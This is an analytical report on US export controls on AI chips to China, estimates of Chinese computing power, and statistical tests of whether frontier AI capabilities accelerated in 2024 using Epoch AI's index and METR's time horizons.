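The October 2022 rule restricted chips based on their arithmetic speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. It ended sales of Nvidia's A100 to China. Chinese customers had probably bought around 198,000 A100s, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 attempt by the newsletter ChinaTalk to count every AI chip that Chinese companies could use. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept roughly the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower connections. Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in a year. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and coped with the slower connections partly by scheduling computation and data exchange to overlap.

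In October 2023 BIS restricted the A800 and H800 as well, and set a much lower limit on arithmetic speed. It also tightened the rules on chipmaking machines, extending licence requirements to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that since November 2023 sellers have also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. A Chinese company could no longer ship restricted chips to its own data centre in Singapore without a licence, but it could still rent capacity in someone else's data centre.

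Nvidia's next redesign, the H20, had about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200, Nvidia's best chip of that generation, but moved data to and from memory very quickly. By April 2025 Chinese customers had bought about 1.5 million H20s. Analysts usually add up different chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same total arithmetic speed, and by that measure the H20s came to only 224,000 H100e. However, a model has to read its weights from memory for each token it generates, so memory speed matters a great deal at inference. According to ChinaTalk, the H20 was arguably better than the H100 for inference. BIS had defined powerful chips by their arithmetic speed, and a year later reasoning models made inference much more important.

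### The Diffusion Framework and two reversals

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Framework. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that it required licences for the most advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, controlled the weights of closed models. The framework sorted countries into tiers with different access. Worldwide licensing would have made it harder to send chips to China through a third country, but it would also have restricted countries that wanted the chips for themselves. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that the rule could push countries such as Malaysia and India towards Chinese technology.

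The framework formally took effect at once. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* reported that exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, but BIS did not formally withdraw most of it until November 2026. An analyst who followed the European Commission's handbook in February 2025 would have included the framework in the baseline because it was a policy in force. That baseline would have been wrong within three months, although the law had not changed.

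In April 2025 the administration also stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, and it reversed the decision later in the year. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to let Nvidia resume sales so that China would resume shipping materials that American supply chains needed, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The reversal seems to have brought China few chips, since ChinaTalk's count a year later includes no H20 sales after April 2025. A forecaster looking only at chips would have had little reason to expect either decision.

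A rule of 15 January 2026 then made stronger chips, the H200 and similar models, eligible for case-by-case review, replacing a presumption that BIS would refuse a licence. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions including sufficient supply for American customers and testing by an independent laboratory in the United States. The Chinese importer must also vet its users to prevent blacklisted companies from accessing the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

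In December 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, pointed out that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on chips of the H200's generation. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so such a sale would also have roughly doubled the total computing power that ChinaTalk estimated was available to China. But in April 2026 ChinaTalk described the orders as unconfirmed and stuck in "regulatory limbo", and left them out of its count.

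### The rule on rented chips

Renting chips remained legal throughout. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 2026 an American agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 model drew attention to the practice. A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

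Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another embargoed country. BIS counts computing as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, its measure of arithmetic speed. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

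Based on DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours, even a cluster of 760 H100s could have trained V3 in about five months. In a year at 40% of peak speed, it would perform just under 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold. But providers would need more than 1,300 separate data centres of that size to supply a million H100e without licences.

The rule's effect will depend on how BIS applies it. BIS can grant licences, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat matters most to operators who plan to buy more American chips. Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's claims about the legality of past arrangements are contestable.

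### How much computing China has

ChinaTalk divides its estimate by how Chinese companies got access to the chips:

| Source | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chipmakers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented or operated abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
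| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total was about 14% of the world's 20 million H100e. A colleague independently reached nearly the same number by working backwards from the computing that Chinese models need for training and use. A reader of the article cited a Chinese official's statement that China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing at the end of 2025. If the official was counting 16-bit operations, that would be about 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

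Legal purchases are the most certain part of the estimate because the sellers are public companies. The smuggling estimate is much weaker. ChinaTalk simulated smuggling in 2025 many times with different assumptions and got a median of 240,000 H100e. It later raised the median by 30%, to 312,000, in response to news of a criminal case involving a plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

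Later evidence suggests that even the higher figure may be too low. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to trace restricted chips through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries, and examined the ownership of an importer that had handled $4.6 billion worth. In December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. At 700 to 1,000 watts per H100e, a plausible range for chips of 2024 to 2026, that would be 1.5 to 2.1 million H100e, above the top of ChinaTalk's interval for smuggling. The two estimates are eight months apart and may define restricted chips differently, but replacing ChinaTalk's estimate with the higher one would raise China's total to around 4 million H100e.

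ChinaTalk thought the delay in sending data between China and a distant data centre would make large training runs on rented chips impractical. A reader doubted this and thought China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right about the delay, because chips in a training run need fast connections to each other, not to the engineers who started the run.

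### Dated forecasts and what happened

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI surpasses human researchers by the end of 2027. Its computing supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), contains more cautious predictions about chips than the scenario does about AI. Dean expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow by a factor of 2.25 each year and Chinese users' share to stay roughly constant at around 13%. He assumed that the United States would continue to enforce its export controls poorly, that smuggling would be substantial, and that Chinese companies would use about half the computing power outside the United States and China, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore.

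| End of year | World stock, H100e | China at 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 2.3 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 5.2 million |
| 2027 | 100 million | 13 million |

With steady growth during 2026, China would have reached about 2.9 million in April, when ChinaTalk estimated 2.8 million. Dean left out chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's speed, which excludes the H20 and many Chinese designs. Without those chips, ChinaTalk's estimate falls to about 2.5 million, still close to 2.9 million. However, ChinaTalk's interval is wide enough that it is also consistent with many other forecasts.

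In the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, one commenter objected that the supplement had almost ignored Chinese chip production. This made little difference to the world total, since Huawei's expected 2026 output is under 4% of the 25 million H100e that Dean projected for all producers that year. It matters much more for China's total, since domestic chips made up about a third of ChinaTalk's estimate. Smuggled and rented chips made up just over half, so Dean's forecast did well largely because enforcement stayed as weak as he had assumed.

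The assumption that China's share stays constant may already be out of date. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million H100e in 2026, almost as much as Dean projected for the whole industry. To keep a 14% share of the new computing power, China would need to add at least 3.2 million H100e that year, and Huawei will probably provide only about 0.9 million of that. Other Chinese chipmakers, smuggling and rental would have to supply the rest.

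AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that the *AI 2027* scenario has China start merging its computing power into a single national project in 2026 because DeepSeek alone had barely 1% of the world's advanced computing power, while Google had about 15%. No such merger had become public by the end of 2026, when DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai were still releasing competing models. Even an exactly correct forecast of China's total computing power would therefore be little help in estimating what its best-equipped developer could train.

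On 26 October 2026, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report of a South China Morning Post story, reported another forecast, that the computing power China uses remotely from abroad would grow from 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The rule on rented chips took effect 24 days later. The forecast assumed no such rule, so if the total now falls short of 2.8 million, the shortfall will not show that the forecasters misjudged demand or construction.

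### Horinger and Huawei's supply

Estimates for a single site avoid some of the guesswork about smuggling and rental. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on each building in satellite images and worked out how much heat the units could remove. From that, they calculated how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips would have filled each building, allowing four months between sale and installation.

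Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the data centre has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B in operation. Their combined capacity is equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or about 3% to 12% across the interval if Colossus 2's capacity is held fixed. The paper projects growth to 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, when another building should open.

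The 7% compares individual sites, so it is consistent with China's 14% share of the world's computing power, which is spread over many data centres, some of them abroad. For a single large training run, the size of a site matters more than the national total. On paper, a site with 81,000 H100e running for 100 days at 40% of peak speed would perform about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost 30 times the estimate for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and well above the American thresholds. Huawei's less mature software would probably reduce this.

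CFR predicted that Huawei would produce 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI estimates just under 4% for 2026, with Huawei producing 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia producing 5.9 million much faster chips. Even the ends of Epoch AI's intervals most favorable to Huawei put its output at only 6% of Nvidia's.

Memory is the main bottleneck, because leading AI chips use stacks of high-bandwidth memory and Chinese manufacturers make very little of it. Huawei stockpiled and smuggled foreign parts in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 half of Huawei's chips will use a slower kind of memory, 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and 510,000, about a third of the total, will use stockpiled or smuggled memory. It expects the stockpile to run out that year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's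 output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

Huawei's recent growth is a poor guide to its future because some of it came from parts that the company could use only once. Its output rose from 800,000 chips in 2025 to an expected 1.5 million in 2026, and the same growth rate would give 2.8 million in 2027.

### A policy that changes its own baseline

Analysts want to measure the effect of export controls, but the controls also shape the data used to draw the baseline, so analysts can't separate the policy from the trend as they could with o1. OpenAI did not develop o1 in response to compute thresholds, so an analyst could treat it as an outside event and ask what a threshold would achieve before and after it.

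Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Economic models of the time described statistical relationships in past data, such as low unemployment when inflation was high. From this, a government might conclude that it could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Lucas argued that such relationships depend on decisions people make with current policy in mind, so a model that fits past data perfectly can still be wrong about a new policy. Once workers and companies expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and unemployment no longer falls as the model predicted.

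For Chinese computing, the straight line on a log scale becomes

$$y = a(p) + b(p)\,t$$

where *y* is the logarithm of the computing available to Chinese companies, *t* is time, and *p* is the set of controls that they and their suppliers face or expect. A new rule changes *p*, which can change both the level *a* and the slope *b*. Data from 2022 to 2026 come from several values of *p*, so one line fitted to all of them describes an average of policies that no longer exist.

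Subtracting H20 sales from the old trend would clearly overstate the effect of the H20 ban on China's computing power, because the ban also made smuggling more attractive. Chinese customers had been buying the H20 at a rate of roughly 150,000 H100e a year. ChinaTalk's estimates of smuggling rise from 140,000 H100e in 2024 to 312,000 in 2025, an increase slightly larger than a year of H20 sales. These estimates can't prove that smuggled chips replaced the H20, because ChinaTalk's simulation assumed that the ban had raised demand for smuggled chips. The increase also has other causes, including the arrival of Nvidia's much faster Blackwell chips.

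Growth in Chinese computing power also influences export controls. Nvidia's redesigned chips led BIS to rewrite its limits in 2023, and Moonshot's success preceded the review of rented chips in 2026. The faster Chinese computing power grows through a gap in the rules, the more likely the United States is to close it. A projection of rapid growth through the gap can therefore fail partly because that growth prompts new rules.

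### Two baselines for a Chinese pledge

One way to respond is to make a separate forecast for each policy, as IFP did for 2026. It estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much computing power as China that year if it banned all exports of AI chips to China and nobody smuggled any. If the United States instead allowed sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip for the Chinese market, the ratio would fall below four. China would then gain at least six to eight times as much computing power as under the ban, depending on whether its chips came out of the American supply.

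Suppose, with round numbers close to that ratio, that China would add 1 million H100e in a year under strict controls and 7 million without them. China then pledges to add no more than 2 million. The pledge's additionality under policy *p* is

$$A(p) = \max\big(0,\; B(p) - L\big)$$

where *B(p)* is the computing China would add under that policy without the pledge, and *L* is the pledged limit. With strict controls, the pledge achieves nothing, because American rules already keep China below the limit. Without controls, it prevents 5 million H100e.

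The European Commission's handbook favours the baseline with current controls because they are in force, which puts the pledge's value at zero. That may be too low. The United States reversed its H20 decision within months and never enforced the Diffusion Framework, so a pledge could insure against the controls being dropped. If there were a 20% chance of that during the year, the pledge's expected effect would be 1 million H100e.

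The choice of baseline matters more if China makes the pledge in exchange for the United States lifting its controls. The pledge would cut China's new computing power from 7 million H100e to 2 million compared with a world without controls, but 2 million is double what China would add under current controls. An American negotiator deciding whether to accept should use the baseline with current controls, because those are what the United States would give up. The baseline without controls shows how much restraint China would have to exercise after the deal.

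Neither baseline is simple to build. Nobody has observed China without controls since 2022, and "current controls" could mean the rules as written or as BIS enforces them. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), the research firm Rhodium Group compares a transactional approach to China with robust enforcement and considers a path between them more likely than either.

### Did the controls slow China or help it?

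Chinese companies' accounts mostly suggest that the controls slowed them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model and that DeepSeek still ran most of its inference on Western hardware. Longer remarks by Liang later leaked. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines what he said about Huawei's systems and DeepSeek's computing, and leaves open how close China is to training frontier models entirely on domestic chips.

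According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases and expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. If each new Moonshot model arrived about two months behind the frontier, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, and no other company released anything better, a 12-month wait would raise the open-weight lag just before the next release from about eight months to 14. Releases from other Chinese companies would probably reduce that lag somewhat. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate the harm from a rule they want relaxed, although Moonshot gave this estimate privately, if the sources are right.

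In testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Chan attributed Chinese developers' shortage of computing to both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The baseline for China's computing power without controls should therefore not be set at the US level by default.

The opposing argument is that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient. The usual example is DeepSeek's design for V3, and SemiAnalysis also cites ways of serving many users at once with fewer chips. Scarcity probably did push them this way, but American companies were short of chips too and had strong reasons to save computing power. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so its rivals can apply them to larger clusters. If controls cut a Chinese developer's chips to a third, its methods would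 have to become three times as efficient as they would have been without the controls to leave it no worse off. Gundlach and colleagues found that part of the efficiency gain comes from larger budgets, which makes this harder still.

The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and are beginning to train them. But the restrictions on machinery and memory hurt the chipmakers. Epoch AI expects these restrictions to keep SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturing partner, at processes equivalent to 5 nanometres or worse until at least the end of the decade, with about half the transistor density of its Taiwanese rival TSMC. A policy that restricted only finished chips might have helped Huawei considerably more.

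Up to 2026, there is stronger evidence that the controls slowed Chinese developers than that they backfired. DeepSeek reportedly suffered a delay, and Chinese companies went to the effort of renting and smuggling Nvidia chips when they could have bought domestic ones. The argument that controls will eventually backfire is mostly about the 2030s. Huawei plans to stack layers of transistors to get around SMIC's limits, but the first AI chip made this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's equivalent. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter who defended the *AI 2027* forecast still thought China had a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, because China might by then make its own advanced lithography machines while American data centres ran short of electricity.

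## 2025 to mid-2026: testing whether the 2024 acceleration was real

By early 2025 some researchers suspected that AI capabilities had begun to improve faster during 2024. If so, any baseline that extended the 2023 trend was too low. This was hard to test because record-setting models come out only every month or two, their scores are uncertain, and a few good releases in a row can look like a new trend.

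### A bend in April 2024

Epoch AI looked for a break in its capabilities index, the ECI. It started with 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record on release. It then fitted a line that can bend once:

$$y = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\; t-\tau)$$

The last term is zero until *τ*, so the slope is *b* before *τ* and *b* + *c* after it, and the two segments meet at *τ*. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for *τ* and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it.

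A line that can bend will always fit at least as well as a straight one. To allow for this, Epoch AI compared the two with a score called BIC, for which lower is better:

$$\text{BIC} = n\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + k\,\ln n$$

Here *n* is the number of models, RSS is the sum of squared errors and *k* is the number of parameters. The straight line scored 50.4 and the bent one 47.0. The bend reduced the squared errors by about 40%, but the penalty for two extra parameters cancelled more than half of the gain. The bent line also won in about 80% of 2,000 resampled versions of the data. This evidence is decent but some way from conclusive, especially because BIC counts *τ* as one ordinary parameter, and searching over many dates gives more chances to find a bend that fits by chance than that penalty accounts for.

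The 90% intervals are wide, running from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for the date of the trend break. Even the latest of those dates is before OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, which makes it harder to argue that reasoning models caused the acceleration.

The shape of the bent line explains part of this. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to 10 record-setting models without reasoning training and 13 with it. The first group improved by 6 points a year and the second by 14. When o1 appeared, the line for reasoning models was nearly 5 points above the other. A bent line can't jump, so it has to steepen early to reach the higher level. The two separate lines, if extended, cross in early February 2024, seven months before o1. A jump in September could therefore show up as a bend in the spring, so the date of the bend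 is weak evidence about its cause.

Progress also seems to have sped up among models without reasoning training. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later, and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 after another year. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a year of almost no gain with a year of about 11 points. GPT-4's score is uncertain, with an interval from 121 to 130, but even if it were 122, progress would have been more than twice as fast in the second year as in the first.

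### Did METR's new tasks stretch the scale?

When Epoch AI ran the same analysis on METR's time horizons, it found a 40% speed-up from October 2024. METR's revised task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, then made recent progress look even faster. It shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the trend since 2024. METR had increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

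Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked how the two versions relate. Costa took seven models that METR had measured on both and fitted a line to the logarithms of their horizons:

$$\log_2 h_{\text{new}} = \alpha + \beta\,\log_2 h_{\text{old}}$$

If *β* were 1, the revision would have multiplied every horizon by the same factor and left the doubling time unchanged. Costa estimated *β* at 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390, so one doubling on the old tasks corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, which accounts for most of the fall to 131. The doubling time therefore fell mostly because the scale changed, and the fall shouldn't count as new evidence of acceleration.

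In METR's list of old and new estimates, nearly all of the stretch comes from two versions of GPT-4, whose horizons fell. Among the five newer models, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the slope is close to 1. Lowering only the oldest models steepens the line between 2023 and 2025. A uniform stretch couldn't produce a bend, because it would steepen the trend equally before and after 2024.

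The original tasks avoid this problem and also show an acceleration. On those tasks the doubling time was 196 days over the whole period, 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. METR gives no confidence interval for the 109-day figure, which is based on the fewest models.

### Eight curves and four measures

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tested how well eight curves predict scores not used to fit them. It tried all eight on each of four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning problems.

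| Curve | Equation | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for each type of model | constant for each type, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with at most one break | *a* + *bt*, with *b* free to change once | changes once or not at all |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | rises steadily |
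| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | rises |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | becomes infinite at *t*₀ |

For the ECI, Epoch AI used a method called expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far the curve's predictions missed the scores of later models. It then added the next model to the fitting data and repeated the test until no models were left. Epoch AI had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on their errors over the six months after each cutoff. Six months is long enough to count as a forecast and still leaves some data to test it on.

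They also checked whether the winning curve depended on a few data points. They dropped each model in turn or, with daily data, a tenth of the days, and kept a curve as a contender if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. They then repeated everything with the data prepared in other ways, and the broad conclusions held. One version used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another filled in values between records so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like a burst of progress.

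On the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index, fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several of the accelerating curves also predicted well, and Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

Cross-validation keeps future scores out of each fit, but the curves being compared were still chosen with hindsight. In June 2024 nobody outside the developers could have proposed a separate line for reasoning models, because none were public yet. Epoch AI also points out that the label "reasoning model" covers several changes. Within a few months, developers increased inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and began having models write out their reasoning.

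### Curves that agree on the past

Six months is a short forecast for policy, and over longer periods the choice of curve matters a great deal. Three scores from Epoch AI's data, about 18 months apart, illustrate this: GPT-4 at 126.2 in March 2023, o1-mini at 136.6 in September 2024 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6 in March 2026. A line that bends in September 2024, a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola can all pass exactly through these points. Between March 2023 and March 2026, the four curves never differ by more than about 2.5 points, roughly the uncertainty in a single recent model's score.

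| Curve | June 2026 | March 2027 | March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bent line | 162 | 173 | 188 |
| Quadratic | 163 | 180 | 206 |
| Exponential | 164 | 186 | 230 |
| Hyperbola | 165 | 195 | 337 |

Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026. The interval around that score, 159.3 to 165.8, contains all four predictions. By March 2027 the predictions are 22 points apart. Roughly five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so this gap is more than four doublings, or a factor of about 20. The hyperbola becomes infinite around November 2028, which is not a literal forecast.

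By mid-August 2026 no model had beaten Claude Fable 5, while the three accelerating curves had reached 167 to 170. This favours the bent line, but only slightly, because the record always falls behind a rising curve between releases.

### The measure without an acceleration

A single straight line predicted best on the fourth measure, *WeirdML*, which tests whether language models can do machine learning on unfamiliar data. In one task, the model is given sets of 512 points. Some of the points in each set trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise. The model must write a program that learns to recognise the shape from 1,000 labelled examples. The program has two minutes to run on one graphics chip, and the model gets five attempts.

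Epoch AI suggests that these restrictions might explain the result, since developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on working with so few attempts and no outside tools. *Agentic WeirdML* reports that two models from 2026 scored higher when they could work more freely as agents. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 11.5 points on average and GPT-5.5 gained 3.3, mostly by getting close to the best known score more reliably. The restrictions evidently do hide some ability, but finding out whether they also hide an acceleration would require giving models from 2023 and 2024 the same freedom.

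The simpler explanation is a lack of data, because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The same problem affects *WeirdML Time Horizons*, in which the benchmark's creator converts the scores into a measure like METR's. The creator couldn't afford to pay people to attempt the 17 tasks, and instead used four AI models to estimate how long a human researcher would need. On those estimates, time horizons doubled every 4.8 months from June 2023 to February 2026, with no visible bend, but only a couple of the ten models measured came before METR's apparent break. The estimated human times are also uncertain, because the creator's own estimates for three tasks were three to eight times lower than the AI models'.

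WeirdML's constant doubling time of 4.8 months lies between METR's doubling times of seven months before the break and about four months after it. WeirdML therefore doesn't confirm the acceleration, but it includes too few early models to provide much evidence against it.

### Unequal intervals

All these tests compare slopes, and a slope is meaningful only if one point on the scale represents the same amount of progress everywhere. Suppose true capability is *C* and the measured score is *g*(*C*), where *g* is some function that always rises. The measured rate of progress is then

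$$\frac{dy}{dt} = g'(C)\,\frac{dC}{dt}$$

If *g* gets steeper at higher levels, *y* will accelerate even when *C* improves at a constant rate. The scores would still rank the models correctly, so the rankings can't reveal the problem.

The ECI's intervals depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve as capability rises. On that assumption, going from 50% to 73% on a test takes as much extra capability as going from 73% to 88%. A different rising curve might fit the scores about as well and give different intervals.

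METR's scale has a natural unit, the hour, but its measurements depend on the choice of tasks. METR combines very short software tasks with longer ones and fits one curve per model to all of them. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than the short tasks do, steady progress will look faster once models have mastered the short tasks. Newer benchmarks that emphasise reasoning could have a similar effect on the ECI. In that case, agreement between the two measures would not confirm that the acceleration was real, because both would have the same flaw.

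The timing counts somewhat against this explanation for METR's data. In March 2023, GPT-4 already had a horizon of about five minutes on the original tasks, so frontier models were past the shortest tasks well before the apparent break in 2024.

Comparing models released at about the same time is more informative. o1 scored 142.7 on the ECI in December 2024, and two months later GPT-4.5, a much larger model without reasoning training, scored 137.6. That ranking doesn't depend on the size of a point, although it could depend on the choice of benchmarks. The objection therefore does little to weaken the evidence for a jump in level. But the steeper slope afterwards, which matters most for a long forecast, does depend on the size of a point.

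Policymakers can avoid some of the difficulty by tying pledges to particular tasks, because the date on which a model first completes a task is the same on any scale. Predictions of that date still depend on the scale, since a trend that is straight on one will be curved on another.

### Mathematics, code and missing compute figures

The three measures that accelerated draw heavily on mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning and which developers have targeted. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, at very different levels, but these trends aren't evidence that progress in those fields accelerated. A regulator might reasonably use the faster slope in a baseline for hacking, which is close to METR's tasks, but has little reason to assume it for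 persuasion or advice on laboratory work.

Costa also notes that capability might have accelerated because training compute grew faster or because each FLOP produced more capability. Distinguishing these explanations requires a compute estimate and a METR time horizon for the same models, and only seven of the 62 models in Costa's sample had both. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed models, including all those released in 2026. Of the 71 quantitative results that Costa examined, 52 came from METR's programme, so a flaw in METR's tasks would affect most of the evidence.

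The count of seven is too low because Costa used only METR's revised suite. Epoch AI's table of the older measurements has compute estimates for 15 models, including DeepSeek's V3 and R1. But most of the additional models were well behind the frontier, so they don't help much to explain what happened there.

### An S-curve and its predicted plateau

Some researchers doubted that growth was even exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of METR's 15 record-setting models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025:

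$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *h* is the time horizon, *d* the release date and *γ* the ceiling. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling. Ge and colleagues put that point at 6 June 2025. METR had measured time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released shortly before that date, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released shortly after. The ceiling must therefore be around 200 minutes.

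Seven weeks before the paper's date, METR had published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon. That could have been a measurement error, since the interval went as low as 110 minutes. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon it later put at about 12 hours. Excluding publicly available tasks lowers that estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is still more than twice the ceiling, so the simple S-curve failed almost immediately.

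The curve had fitted the earlier data well because Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors measured in minutes. A 20% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is more than half an hour, while a tenfold error on GPT-2, whose horizon was about two seconds, is less than half a minute. A handful of models from 2025 therefore determined most of the curve's shape. METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors.

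Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, in which the time horizon is a product of two technologies:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

The base model's ability, *b*, and reasoning ability, *r*, each follow an S-curve, with estimated inflection points in November 2024 for the base model and on 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, keeps growing while later technologies take over from earlier ones, and levels off after the last one. An exponential forecast therefore assumes that new breakthroughs will keep arriving. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they judged their model on the data they fitted it to, and that it has more parameters than METR's.

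METR rejects S-curves because it has seen no slowdown, and an S-curve's ceiling is almost impossible to estimate before growth slows. An S-curve that has reached 5% of its ceiling is only 5% below a pure exponential, a difference far too small to see in time horizon data.

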